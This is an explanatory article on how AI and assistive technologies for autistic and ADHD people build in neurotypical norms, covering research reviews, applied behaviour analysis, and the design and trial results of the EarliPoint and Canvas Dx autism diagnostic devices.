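# How AI systems designed for neurodivergent people enforce neurotypical norms, and the alternatives proposed

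## What neurotypical norms are and how they can enter an AI system

Neurodivergent people, such as autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or dyslexia, have minds that work differently from what their society treats as normal. Researchers and companies build several kinds of AI systems for them. Diagnostic classifiers use video, speech or movement to estimate whether a child is likely to be autistic or have ADHD. Social robots act as practice partners for conversation and play, and smartglasses label for the wearer the emotion a face seems to show. Other systems include games that train attention, wearable sensors that detect repetitive movement or signs of distress, and chatbots that give advice on wording a message or dealing with a colleague.

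Many AI systems designed for neurodivergent people compare the user with neurotypical people, whose minds work in the way a society treats as normal, and some try to make the user more like them. This comparison is often part of the system's purpose, whereas general-purpose software misjudges neurodivergent people as a side effect. For example, *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) mentions hiring tools that may score a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence.

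### Norms and neurodiversity

Kassiane Asasumasu, an autistic activist, coined the word "neurodivergent" and meant it broadly. According to *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity* (Zaneva, Coll-Martín and colleagues, 2024), she included epilepsy, post-traumatic stress disorder, Parkinson's disease and cluster headaches, while other writers use the word mainly for developmental conditions such as autism and dyslexia. Both uses include autism and ADHD.

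Neurodiversity is the view that such differences are part of human variation and not in themselves defects. Popular accounts credit the idea to Judy Singer's 1998 honours thesis. Zaneva and colleagues follow more recent archival work that traces it to 1990s email lists and forums, where many people developed it together.

Neuronormativity means treating neurotypical behaviour as the standard for everyone. The word "norm" can mean either what most people do or what people ought to do, so it is easy to miss the step from one to the other. For example, even if most people in a country look at the person who is speaking to them, it does not follow that everyone ought to, or that someone who looks away is listening badly.

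### What autism and ADHD are

In the United States and many other countries, clinicians diagnose autism using the criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. A child must show persistent deficits in three areas of social communication and at least two of four types of restricted or repetitive behaviour. The criteria, as reproduced by the CDC, the US public health agency, include "abnormalities in eye contact and body language" as examples of a deficit in nonverbal communication, so unusual eye contact counts towards the diagnosis. *Autism spectrum disorder* (Frith, 2026) describes autism as a neurodevelopmental disorder with a largely genetic basis but still no objective biomarker. Clinicians have no blood test or brain scan to confirm the diagnosis, so they rely on what they observe and what people report.

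Autistic people's own accounts tend to begin with experience. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), a US organisation run by autistic people, describes autism in *What is autism?* as a developmental disability that affects how autistic people live and experience the world. It says "autistic people" rather than "people with autism" because it sees autism as part of the person. In a longer text, which Cal Poly Humboldt reproduces for its students, ASAN calls autism a normal part of life. ASAN accepts the word "disability", but in *Our Motto* it objects to trying to cure autism or get rid of it.

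Clinicians define ADHD as a neurodevelopmental disorder of hyperactivity, impulsivity and difficulty with functions such as sustained attention and working memory. It affects about 8% of children worldwide, according to *A Qualitative Study of the Lived Experience of Children with ADHD* (Ling and Diamond, 2025). Ling and Diamond asked six open questions of 12 children aged 8 to 14, all taking stimulant medication. Seven named hyperactivity or extra energy as a symptom, and five of those seven also said they liked the energy. Five of the 12 described trouble controlling their attention, but only two of those five said it bothered them. One boy listed being unable to focus as a symptom and "my hyperfocus", meaning unusually intense concentration, as the thing he liked. The sample is too small to represent everyone with ADHD, but the children's answers fit neither a purely negative description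 of it nor a purely positive one. Some writers on neurodiversity go further and rename inattention "interest-based attention", a term discussed in *Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)-Related Strengths in Adults*. The new name matters for design because a person whose attention follows interest may need more interesting work rather than more practice at concentrating.

### The deficit model and the social model

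In the deficit model, the difference is a fault in the person, and the job of a therapist or device is to reduce or repair it. This model is closely related to what disability scholars call the medical model. Schuck, Tagavi and colleagues (2021), autistic and non-autistic authors, many of them behavioural clinicians, point out in *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention* that the medical model links diagnosis to treatment. A person must have an impairment to get the diagnosis, and the impairment then becomes the thing to treat.

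On the social model of disability, an impairment disables a person only where society fails to accommodate it. Suppose a boy covers his ears and runs out of a noisy school canteen. Staff following the deficit model would teach him to tolerate the noise, while staff following the social model would make the canteen quieter.

Many neurodiversity advocates accept neither model in its strict form. According to Schuck and colleagues, these advocates trace an autistic person's difficulties to a poor fit between the person and their surroundings, so support can target either or both. The boy might get ear defenders and a quieter corner. Scholars call this middle position interactionist. It allows technology that helps an individual and rules out only the assumption that the individual must always be the one to change.

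Frith objects that neurodiversity advocates deny that autism is a disorder, yet rely on the diagnosis of a disorder to claim support. She adds that the neurodiversity framework suits people diagnosed late far better than those diagnosed in early childhood. Her first objection is strongest against anyone who holds that society causes all of the difficulty. It is weaker against ASAN, which calls autism a disability, and against the interactionists, who expect some people to need a great deal of help. Zaneva and colleagues think it is a mistake to believe that the neurodiversity movement leaves out people with the highest support needs.

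In technology, the deficit model is most visible in what designers choose to build. In *Bringing the autistic lifeworld to supportive technology design*, van Huizen, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) give the example of Probo, a social robot intended to improve speech and eye contact in autistic children, and refer to numerous other robots meant to reduce repetitive behaviour. They suspect that non-autistic designers find it hard to imagine an autistic user's needs, so they fall back on their own habits or on textbook lists of deficits.

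### Applied behaviour analysis and "indistinguishable" children

Much of this technology uses a method from applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy that breaks wanted behaviour into steps and rewards each one. A therapist might teach a child to respond to their name by rewarding first a turn of the head, then a glance, then a longer look. The method suits automation because a robot can give the prompt, a camera can detect the response, and a program can deliver the reward at once and as often as necessary.

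The psychologist Ivar Lovaas made the therapy widely known with a study of very young autistic children at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children* (1987), he hypothesized that intensive treatment would allow some of them to "catch up with their normal peers by first grade". Nineteen children received more than 40 hours of one-to-one treatment a week for at least two years, and a comparison group of 19 received 10 hours or less. Children were assigned to groups based on whether enough staff were available, not at random. Lovaas counted a child as functioning normally if the child had an IQ in the normal range, finished first grade in an ordinary class and moved up to second grade. Nine of the 19 children in the intensive group met these criteria, compared with one of 40 in the comparison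 group and a second, outside control group combined.

"Indistinguishable" comes from the same paper, where Lovaas reported that school staff found the most successful children indistinguishable from their normal friends. He used the word to describe a result, but it came to stand for the aim as well. A 1993 follow-up by McEachin, Smith and Lovaas (abstract on the website of Autism Partnership, a therapy provider) described eight of the nine as "indistinguishable from average children" on tests of intelligence and adaptive behaviour. In *The potential benefits of intensive behavioral intervention*, the Lovaas Institute still tells parents that their child may come to appear indistinguishable from peers.

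The treatment also aimed to make the children more like other children. One first-year goal was to reduce what Lovaas called self-stimulatory behaviour, such as rocking and hand-flapping. This is now called stimming, and many autistic people do it to regulate themselves. Therapists ignored the behaviour, used time-outs, taught more socially acceptable substitutes and, as a last resort, shouted "no" or slapped the child on the thigh. Lovaas doubted that anyone could repeat the results without such punishments. To get children into ordinary preschools, the project sometimes withheld the diagnosis of autism. If a child became known as autistic during the first year, staff encouraged a move to another school for a fresh start.

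ABA has changed considerably since then. Schuck and colleagues describe newer forms that are used in natural settings and follow the child's motivation, and electric shocks and slaps are no longer widely accepted. The evidence on its benefits and harms is still disputed. AI designers could adopt both a technique from the 1987 study and its test of success, which was how closely the child came to resemble other children.

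### Masking and the double empathy problem

Masking, or camouflaging, means hiding or suppressing neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical, for instance by holding one's hands still in a meeting when they want to move. Frith distinguishes it from compensation, in which a person reaches the same end by another route, such as learning explicit rules for a social skill that others learn intuitively. She doubts that anyone can draw a firm line between masking and the impression management that everybody practises, but her distinction is still useful for technology. A program that explains what a colleague probably meant helps with compensation, while one that rewards a child for keeping their hands still may be teaching the child to mask. A sensor that records only whether the hands are still cannot show whether the child is calm or making an effort.

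Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, questioned the more basic assumption that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the autistic person has failed. Psychologists had long explained autism as a deficit in "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, Milton (2012) replied that non-autistic people often badly misread autistic people. In what he named the double empathy problem, two people with different outlooks each fail to understand the other. The problem goes unnoticed as a shared one because autistic people experience these breakdowns all the time, while non-autistic people experience them rarely and can explain them away by calling the other person disordered.

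Milton argued the point from sociology and presented no measurements, so at this stage it is a thesis rather than a finding. If it is right, a device that trains only the autistic person addresses half of the problem. Milton granted that autistic people often lack insight into neurotypical people, but added that many have had to live in neurotypical society and so have learned more about it than neurotypical people have learned about them.

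### Five places where a norm can enter

A hypothetical tablet app is meant to help a ten-year-old girl with ADHD pay attention in class. She listens best while looking out of the window. A neurotypical norm can enter the app at five points, shown here with invented figures.

| Place | How the norm enters | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| Label | People attach an answer to each training example, and the system learns to reproduce their idea of normal behaviour. | Adults watch video clips of lessons and mark every pupil who looks away from the teacher as "not attentive". |
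| Measurement | A reading becomes high or low by comparison with a reference group, the people whose average behaviour counts as normal. | The girl faces the teacher for 40% of the lesson, which the app scores as poor because pupils without ADHD average 75%. |
| Target | A norm-aligning target makes typical behaviour the goal towards which the system tries to move the user. | The developers set her goal at 75%. |
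| Feedback | Rewards and corrections teach the user, moment by moment, which behaviour is right. | She earns a star for facing the teacher, and the tablet buzzes when she turns to the window. |
| Outcome measure | The scale or test in a trial determines what counts as success. | The researchers report that the app works because she now faces the teacher for longer, and nobody checks whether she remembers more of the lesson. |

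Changing one of the five need not change the others. Suppose the developers asked the girl what she wanted, and she said she wanted to know what the homework was. They could quickly replace the target, but a classifier trained on the old labels would still mark her as inattentive whenever she looked out of the window. A typical standard is also not always imposed. She might want to look attentive because the teacher keeps telling her off, and then the goal of 75% would be partly her own.

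Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cripping AI* that AI research has seldom examined who makes these choices. They draw on crip theory, a branch of disability scholarship that challenges the idea of a normal body and mind. Citing earlier literature reviews, they claim that systems designed for neurodivergent people often emphasise diagnostic categories and aim to bring users' behaviour into line with neurotypical norms, for example by having them maintain eye contact or regulate their attention. They add that recent projects have applied generative AI to both diagnosis and intervention. They also warn that such systems may reinforce the belief that disability is a defect. Reviewing published systems could test the claim about what designers commonly do, but a count of design goals could not show whether the systems reinforce that belief.

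## What reviews of the research found

Tang and colleagues cite five works for their claim that systems for neurodivergent people often sort them by diagnosis and steer them towards neurotypical behaviour. One of these, *Counterventions* (2023) by Williams, Boyd and Gilbert, is a reflection on research of this kind. The other four are literature reviews of technology for autistic children, wearable devices for autistic people, technology for people with ADHD, and social computing (systems people use to communicate with each other, such as social networks and video calls). A 2024 review of robots for autistic people addresses similar questions.

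All five reviews cover research in human-computer interaction, the part of computer science that studies how people use technology. The reviewers examined the assumptions behind each design and did not test whether the systems worked. Their most useful counts cover what each system was for and whether neurodivergent people had a say in it.

### What the systems were for

The most detailed count of purposes comes from Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Agency of Autistic Children in Technology Research*. In April 2017 they searched 13 databases and journals and found 2,083 items. They kept only full-length papers on the design or evaluation of a technology for autistic children under 10, which left 185 papers from 148 projects. They developed their categories of purpose while reading, and gave a paper two purposes when one did not cover it.

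| Purpose | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social skills | 89 | Games and robots that teach emotion recognition, imitation, conversation or vocabulary |
| Therapy | 31 | Robots in therapy sessions, software for ABA |
| Behaviour analysis | 25 | Sensors and video analysis that classify a child's behaviour to suggest a diagnosis or track progress |
| Education | 25 | Science lessons, storytelling, learning how to learn |
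| Assistive technology | 22 | Apps that speak for a child who taps pictures, visual timetables |
| Well-being | 7 | Rooms full of lights and sounds to explore, objects made for one particular child |

The counts add up to 199 because some papers appear twice. Spiel and colleagues say in one place that education makes up 25% of the papers, but their total is consistent only with 25 papers, or 14%.

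Social skills are the focus of 48% of the papers. Giving children a good experience is the goal in only 4%, and just one paper describes an attempt to teach classmates about their autistic peers. Spiel and colleagues call the social-skills work one-sided because the child has to learn how neurotypical adults interact, while the adults don't have to learn anything about the child.

However, the 48% is not a count of targets that align children with neurotypical norms, because the category includes five papers on vocabulary and grammar and three on speech, which schools teach to every child. Another 13 papers are on recognising emotions and seven are on joint attention, meaning attending to the same thing as another person. These are closer to what Tang and colleagues mean, but the label does not show whether a program explained other people's expressions to a child or drilled the child in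 producing them.

Spiel and colleagues also place assistive technology under the deficit model because they argue that a communication aid presupposes a child who lacks something. This is the weakest part of their argument, since a girl who cannot speak and uses a tablet to ask for a drink has gained something on any view of disability. Their complaint about who controls the device is stronger. The girl can say only what the designers included, so if nobody has given her a way to say "leave me alone", she cannot use the tablet to refuse.

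Behaviour analysis is probably the closest of the six categories to present-day AI. Its systems mostly used video or wearable sensors, and the child usually took no active part. In the three papers on monitoring play, the child played with a social robot and had no obvious way of knowing that it was collecting data for adults.

Williams and Gilbert (2020), in *Perseverations of the Academy*, surveyed wearable devices for autistic people and found that researchers concentrated mainly on social skills training. They thought wearables might be better suited to helping people regulate emotions, combine sensory information with movement, or plan and organise tasks. Baillargeon, Yoon and Zhang (2024), in *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?*, report that the designers of 90% of the technologies in the survey named deficits that the device would replace with typical behaviour, while only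 10% of the technologies addressed needs such as emotional and sensory regulation.

The main source on ADHD is *ADHD and Technology Research Investigated by Neurodivergent Readers* (2022) by Spiel, Hornecker, Williams and Good. They examined how computing researchers describe ADHD, what those researchers aim for, and what part people with ADHD play in the work. They concluded that designers largely use technology to reduce the experiences of ADHD that disrupt neurotypical standards of behaviour. This conclusion closely matches what Tang and colleagues say about neurotypical norms.

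Naba Rizvi, a computer scientist who identifies as autistic, led the review of robots, *Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Inclusion?* (2024). It covers 142 papers on human-robot interaction, according to UC San Diego Today's *Computer science researchers are getting it wrong when it comes to autism*. Rizvi's dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), has a chapter on the same subject. It reports that most of the papers aimed to treat the user and that the medical model was the most common view of autism. Most studies that recorded users' eye contact did so for therapy, skills training or diagnosis. The more human-like robots tended to act as mentors to the autistic person. Only 13.9% of the studies used robots that did not look human, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer them.

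Research in social computing is more mixed. Baillargeon and colleagues searched the library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science, for work from January 2013 to June 2023 and narrowed 863 results to 84 papers. They first tried to classify each paper by its model of disability, but found this too difficult and recorded the motive for each project instead.

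| Motive | Papers |
|---|---|
| Understanding how neurodivergent people already socialise | 23 |
| Improving productivity | 17 |
| Reducing negative symptoms | 16 |
| Helping people say what they want to say, without prescribing it | 15 |
| Strengthening relationships | 13 |

The reviewers describe this research as "largely medicalized". They associate two motives, productivity and symptom reduction, with the medical model, and these account for 33 papers. They also say that many of the 13 papers on relationships blamed neurodivergent traits for difficulties with family and friends. But they say the other two motives, which account for 38 papers (45%), fit the social model best, so their figures show a nearly even split between the two models.

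They also left out therapy, skills training and purely diagnostic systems, because they wanted to study open-ended communication. Tang and colleagues cite the review for a claim about diagnosis and behavioural training, but it excludes the systems most likely to diagnose people or train their behaviour. The review adds evidence that the deficit model also appears in tools with no therapeutic purpose. For example, one project built a social media app for people with intellectual disabilities to eliminate their "learned helplessness".

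### Whether neurodivergent people had a say

The reviewers measured involvement in different ways, so their percentages do not form a single scale.

| Review | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spiel and colleagues, autistic children | Projects that used participatory design | 7.3% |
| | Papers in which children helped define the system's purpose | 1.6% |
| Rizvi, robots | Studies without autistic people's perspectives at any stage | Nearly one-fifth |
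| Baillargeon and colleagues, social computing | Papers that involved neurodivergent people in requirements, design and evaluation | 13% |
| | Papers that involved them in evaluation only | 56% |
| | Papers that did not involve them directly | 20% |

In participatory design, the people a system is meant for share in the decisions about it. In most of the papers on autistic children (76%), researchers instead based their designs on what they had read about the subject. Twenty-one projects brought other people into the design process, but only ten included the children meant to use the technology. The others relied on people such as teachers, therapists and relatives.

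Researchers also tended to involve autistic people late. An autistic man who tries out a finished robot can say that its voice is too loud, but it is too late to ask him whether he wants a robot at all. This is how most robot studies could include autistic people at some stage while, as Rizvi told UC San Diego Today, nearly 90% of the researchers never asked autistic people whether they needed the technology. The figure for autistic children is even lower, at 1.6%, or three papers. Age may explain some of that gap, since it is harder to ask a four-year-old than an adult what a project should be for.

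The 56% for social computing probably overstates the exclusion. In 45 of the 84 papers, researchers studied an existing technology. If they interviewed autistic people about Facebook, for example, they could not have involved them in designing it, so "evaluation only" may be the only category that fits. The 20% with no direct involvement is harder to excuse, because every paper in the collection was supposed to be about neurodivergent users and their social needs.

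Neurotypical people took part in 63% of the social computing papers, usually as parents, teachers or medical experts. Their samples were on average about twice as large as the neurodivergent ones, but the median was eight people for both, so a few large surveys probably account for much of the difference. Parents were also often in the room, and a teenager may well describe her social life differently when her mother is listening. Only one paper explicitly mentioned letting participants choose whether to have a parent with them at the interview.

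How studies recruited neurodivergent participants also affected their findings. Baillargeon and colleagues contrast studies that recruited through skills-training centres with studies that recruited online. The first group described people who gave away personal information and depended on their peers' approval, and recommended protective restrictions. A designer who read only these studies would build a very restrictive social network. Of the studies that recruited online, one found autistic users better than neurotypical users at spotting malicious links, and another found autistic young adults more cautious about privacy than others their age.

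Boys were also overrepresented. Across the papers on autistic children that reported gender, there were nine boys for every girl, while Spiel and colleagues give a ratio of about two to one for diagnoses. If developers use such samples to decide what autism looks like, their systems will mostly reflect autism in boys.

The ADHD reviewers found that few researchers invited people with ADHD to help create the technology or used their experience to set its aims. The reviewers also looked for signs of resistance in researchers' accounts of their participants, and found people challenging the idea that they were deficient. Such resistance is easy to miss. For example, if a boy keeps taking off a headband that measures his attention, researchers may record missing data when he is probably objecting to the headband.

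An example from the review by Baillargeon and colleagues shows the risk of reading papers for unstated meanings. A teacher using an app for children who do not speak reported that she used to discipline a child for making noises. While using the app, she started to look for the child's intention and found that the child was trying to talk about television programmes. The reviewers quote this as an example of the harm done by treating noises as undesirable. But the passage also shows the app changing the teacher's behaviour rather than the child's, and the reviewers praise the same app elsewhere.

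In the other example, a research team attached sensors to autistic children who did not speak. The team wrote that the electrodes left a sticky residue and caused "mild skin irritation", and that they tried a cloth harness in response but found the data quality and fit poor. Baillargeon and colleagues call the irritation painful, a word the team did not use, and say the sensor was ruled out because it was hard to distribute, not because of the irritation. They are right that the team worried about cost and distribution, but they understate the team's attempt to deal with the discomfort.

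### How far the numbers apply to AI

None of these reviews reports a separate figure for AI. Spiel and colleagues counted tablet apps, large shared screens and interactive toys alongside systems that classify behaviour. A count of robots can also include some that don't use AI, because a robot can follow a fixed script or be controlled by a researcher in the next room. The reviews therefore show what designers of technology for neurodivergent people have usually aimed for. It is reasonable to infer that designers who use machine learning have the same aims, since they often work on the same problems and read the same earlier papers, but nobody has confirmed this by counting.

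Both reviews are also limited by their age. The search for papers on autistic children ended in April 2017, and the search for papers on social computing ended in June 2023, only a few months after chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. Neither review provides much evidence about the systems that people use in 2026.

The reviews cover clinical research unevenly. Spiel and colleagues searched several autism journals, and 24 of the 65 papers from their most common sources came from psychology. Baillargeon and colleagues searched only ACM publications, and the ADHD reviewers concentrated on computing. Medical researchers often publish diagnostic classifiers and treatment trials in clinical journals instead. Including those would probably raise the share of systems built for diagnosis or treatment, so the reviews are more likely to understate that share than to exaggerate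 it.

The five works that Tang and colleagues cite are also not fully independent. Katta Spiel or Rua Mae Williams is an author of four of them, and Rizvi's dissertation thanks both as collaborators. Researchers who share a theoretical outlook are likely to agree on judgements such as whether a communication aid expresses a deficit model. The overlap therefore matters more for those judgements than for counts, such as how many papers dealt with diagnosis, which anyone can check.

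The reviewers are open about where they stand. The ADHD review is explicitly a first-person reading by neurodivergent researchers, who do not claim that it holds for everyone with ADHD. Baillargeon and colleagues write that what they read often upset and enraged them. Spiel and colleagues disclose that two of them worked on OutsideTheBox, a project in which researchers designed objects with individual autistic children. Only seven of the 185 papers in their review were mainly about children enjoying themselves. These papers make up the well-being category, which comes out best in their analysis, and four of them came from OutsideTheBox.

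Vagnetti, Di Nuovo and colleagues (2024), in *Social Robots*, reviewed recent research from a clinical perspective and called robots a promising tool for supporting autistic people. Their conclusion need not contradict the robot review led by Rizvi. If a robot reliably gets children to make more eye contact, a clinician may count that as a benefit, while a critic may ask who decided that the children needed to make more. Counting design goals cannot settle that disagreement, nor can a trial that measures only eye contact.

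In *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots*, Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues (2024) compared 12 reviews of autism robots published since 2020. They concluded that the main focus of this research ranks second-lowest among autistic people's research priorities.

### What has changed in newer work

Social computing researchers have begun to study a wider range of neurodivergent people. Among the papers that Baillargeon and colleagues collected, one from 2013 to 2018 included participants with ADHD, compared with five from 2019 to mid-2023. The number with dyslexic participants rose from one to four. Autism still accounts for 56% of the later papers, and the reviewers note that few projects made ADHD their main subject.

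The research on social networks changed more noticeably. Before 2020, researchers mostly built new platforms exclusively for neurodivergent people or studied the experiences of carers. Since then, they have paid more attention to communities that neurodivergent people already belong to, and to tools that help groups make sense of things together. Across the whole field, however, the reviewers found no clear trend over the decade in the motives behind the projects.

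According to Tang and colleagues, at least some research on generative AI has so far continued the trends that the earlier reviews describe. They cite a 2025 review by Sohn and colleagues of generative AI in the assessment and treatment of autism as evidence that researchers now use it for both diagnosis and intervention. They also mention work in a different direction, on helping people identify and manage their sensitivity to noise, but give no figures for how common either kind is.

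Rizvi and colleagues interviewed people who build human-like AI for the general public. They found that 12 had not considered the specific accessibility needs of neurodivergent users, although seven showed some awareness of how such users differ. Three creators described what they thought would suit neurodivergent people, but none of them had examined what those people needed. One thought they would need motivational behaviour from a robot to stay engaged, and another suggested "extra persuasive intervention tools". The third expected a chatbot to suit them because it gave simple answers and tolerated spelling mistakes, a feature meant for colleagues who spoke English as a second language.

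## Diagnostic categories as the basis of AI systems

A diagnostic classifier depends on diagnostic categories because developers train it on data from people whom clinicians have already assessed, and because its output is a suggested diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised two well-documented classifiers for autism, EarliPoint and Canvas Dx.

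### How researchers build a classifier

Researchers usually develop diagnostic models in a series of steps, each of which depends on an assumption. They recruit people with and without a diagnosis, record data such as their gaze, speech, movements or questionnaire answers, and label each person with the clinician's diagnosis. They then fit a model that predicts the label from the data, and count how often its predictions match the clinicians' diagnoses.

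Researchers who recruit one group with a condition and one without assume that the groups differ mainly in the condition itself. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* (Jones, Klaiman and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of the measurements behind EarliPoint with 719 children. Among the mothers of the non-autistic children, 48% reported a master's, professional or doctoral degree, compared with 21% of the mothers of the autistic children. A model trained on such groups could learn differences in family background as well as signs of autism. In the second sample of 370 children, which the researchers used to check the test, the figure was 20% in both groups. The test still agreed with clinicians on about four in five children, so the mothers' education probably explains little of its performance.

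The recordings have to reflect the condition rather than the circumstances of the test. For example, *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026) describes a system, built by engineers at the University of Pennsylvania, that scores how well children copy movements from a video. A girl who can copy the movements but finds them boring could get the same low score as one who can't. Eye tracking has similar problems. A 2026 review, *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, lists the choice of video, the child's cooperation, the hardware and the test setting among the factors that can affect the results.

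Using the diagnosis as the label assumes that the clinician is right. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial of Canvas Dx, in which a second specialist reviewed every case and disagreed with the first on 21% of the children. A third specialist settled these disagreements, siding with the reviewer slightly more often than with the specialist who had examined the child. In the EarliPoint trials, clinicians were unsure of 252 of their 1,064 diagnoses.

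The "not autistic" label can be even less reliable. In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, a study of a screening app with 475 toddlers, researchers offered a full autism evaluation only to children who screened positive on a parent questionnaire or whose parents or doctor were concerned. Megerian and colleagues cite a cohort in which 61% of the children later diagnosed as autistic had screened negative on a common test, so some of the toddlers without a full evaluation may have been autistic.

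A model trained to predict a diagnostic label learns whatever predicts that label, which may have little to do with how the condition works. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* recounts early research by Cognoa, the company behind Canvas Dx, which found that 7 of the 93 items in a standard diagnostic interview were enough to classify autism with 99.9% accuracy. The result shows that the interview could be much shorter, but it tells us less about autism, since clinicians use the same interview to make the diagnosis.

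An ADHD classifier shows the problem more clearly. In a 2011 competition, 21 teams tried to predict from brain scans whether a person had one of two types of ADHD or neither, using data on 973 people. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes the most accurate model, which reached 62.5% without using the scans. Its only inputs were age, sex, handedness, IQ scores and the site where researchers had collected the data. None of these measures attention, so the model's predictions relied on which kinds of people in the data tended to have a diagnosis. Later classifiers use richer data, but their developers still need to check that such simple facts do not account for the results.

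In the final step, researchers measure success by agreement with clinicians. Sensitivity is the share of people with the diagnosis whom the classifier identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the classifier correctly rules out. If clinicians have missed an autistic woman because she masks well, and the classifier identifies her as autistic, the researchers would count the result as a false positive, which would lower the classifier's specificity.

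### What a distance from the average means

Here is a simple example, with invented numbers, of a score based on a reference group. Typical children look at the eyes of people in a video for 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard deviation describes how widely the children vary around their average. A boy looks at the eyes for 30% of the time. His standard score, or z-score, is his result minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

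z = (30 − 50) / 10 = −2

If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 2% of typical children score as low as he does. The score is useful for finding children who are unusual in this respect, but it measures only his distance from the average, not his distress, ability or need. His score is −2 whether he finds eyes painful to look at, watches the speaker's mouth because it helps him follow the words, or is more interested in the toy train in the background. There is an obvious reason to help him only in the first case.

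The score also depends on who is in the reference group. If researchers compared the same boy with children who looked at eyes for 35% of the time on average, with the same standard deviation, his score would be an unremarkable −0.5. Researchers in Qatar, who had practical reasons to worry about this, adapted an eye-tracking test for Arabic- and English-speaking populations and describe it in *Development and Validation of a Short Version Eye‐Tracking Paradigm*.

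None of this makes it wrong to compare a person with a reference group. Doctors do the same when they measure a child's height, and a low measurement alone doesn't mean the child needs to be made taller.

### EarliPoint

EarliPoint applies the same idea to individual moments. A child watches about 12 and a half minutes of video, made up of 14 scenes of people interacting, while a camera tracks the child's eyes. To build the test, Jones and colleagues found moments when most of the non-autistic children looked at roughly the same place, then kept those when most of the autistic children looked somewhere else. A child's score reflects where they look at these moments. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, describes this as a comparison with "age-expected reference metrics".

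The reference group is children without an autism diagnosis, some of whom had delays in language or other abilities, so it is broader than "neurotypical children". But the scoring still uses the majority's way of watching as the standard, and it does not show why a child looked elsewhere.

The software gives a score that usually falls between −30 and +30. A score of zero or below means "consistent with autism", above 3 means "not consistent", and anything in between is borderline. The software also gives three indices, for social disability, verbal ability and nonverbal ability, which the developers designed to match the results of standard clinical tests.

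The FDA first cleared EarliPoint in 2022 for children aged 16 to 30 months. According to an FDA summary (2025), its main trial compared the device with expert clinicians in 475 children. Sensitivity was 71.0% and specificity 80.7%, rising to 78.0% and 85.4% among the 335 children whose clinicians were certain of the diagnosis. In 2025 the FDA removed a restriction limiting the device to specialised centres. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorised products, notes that the trial's lead and senior authors co-founded the company and own shares in it.

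In March 2026 the FDA extended the approved age range to seven years, after a second trial. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* reproduces the company's summary, which also explains the new borderline category. For the youngest children, sensitivity rose from 78.0% to 84.8% because the company excluded 12 autistic children with borderline scores from the total. The device correctly identified the same 117 autistic children in both calculations. It is sensible to send a child with an unclear score for further assessment, but the higher percentage does not mean that the device finds more autistic children.

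How often a positive result is correct also depends on where clinicians use the device. About half of the children in the latest figures were autistic, and 81% of the positive results were correct. If only 29% of the children were autistic, as in the Canvas Dx trial, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 233 correct and 133 incorrect positives per 1,000 children, so only 64% of the positive results would be correct. This matters more now that the device is no longer limited to specialised centres.

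In July 2026, EarliPoint's maker announced a partnership with an autism testing provider to offer evaluations across the United States (EarliPoint Health, 2026).

### Canvas Dx

Canvas Dx collects opinions about a child's behaviour instead of measuring it with a sensor. A parent or other caregiver answers a questionnaire in about five minutes and uploads two short home videos. Trained analysts answer questions about the videos, and the child's doctor fills in another questionnaire. The software combines the answers to 64 questions using gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small sets of yes-or-no rules. The result is positive, negative or indeterminate.

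The questions cover needs and distress, such as self-injury, anxiety and negative reactions to stimuli, but also the "appropriateness of eye contact", appropriate play and the quality of social responses. Someone has to decide what is appropriate, so a social norm enters the data before the software calculates anything. DSM-5 also counts unusual eye contact towards a diagnosis, so the developers did not invent this norm.

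The trial took place at 14 sites in six US states. It enrolled 711 children, but just 425 completed it, partly because the pandemic closed many clinics. All were between 18 months and six years old, and a caregiver or doctor was already concerned about their development. Specialists diagnosed 122 as autistic and 263 with other conditions, and found only 40 to be neurotypical.

Canvas Dx was usually right when it gave a definite result, correctly identifying 63 of the 64 autistic children who received one. But it gave no result for 290 children (68.2%), 58 of whom were autistic. Megerian and colleagues write that without the option to give no result, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. These figures are a worst case because they assume that the software would have been wrong about every child it left unclassified.

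| | EarliPoint | Canvas Dx |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Eye movements while watching videos | Questionnaires and two home videos |
| Approved ages | 16 months to 7 years | 18 months to 6 years |
| Children in the main analysis | 812, all with a certain diagnosis | 425 |
| No clear result | 16.7% | 68.2% |
| Sensitivity among children with a clear result | 80.2% | 98.4% |
| Specificity among children with a clear result | 81.3% | 78.9% |
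| Share of all autistic children correctly identified | 69.0% | 51.6% |
| Share of all non-autistic children correctly ruled out | 65.6% | 18.5% |

The last two rows count unclear results as failures, which makes it easier to see how much work each device leaves to clinicians. They don't show which device is better, because the EarliPoint analysis left out every child whose clinician was unsure, while the Canvas Dx trial kept the difficult cases and included few neurotypical children.

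The FDA authorised Canvas Dx in June 2021 as an aid for clinicians, not as a stand-alone test. Cognoa adjusted the thresholds in 2023 to give more definite answers. In April 2025 the FDA (2025) approved a plan that lets the company change the thresholds again, retrain the model and add questions without applying for a new clearance each time. The 2022 results may therefore not apply to the version families use today.

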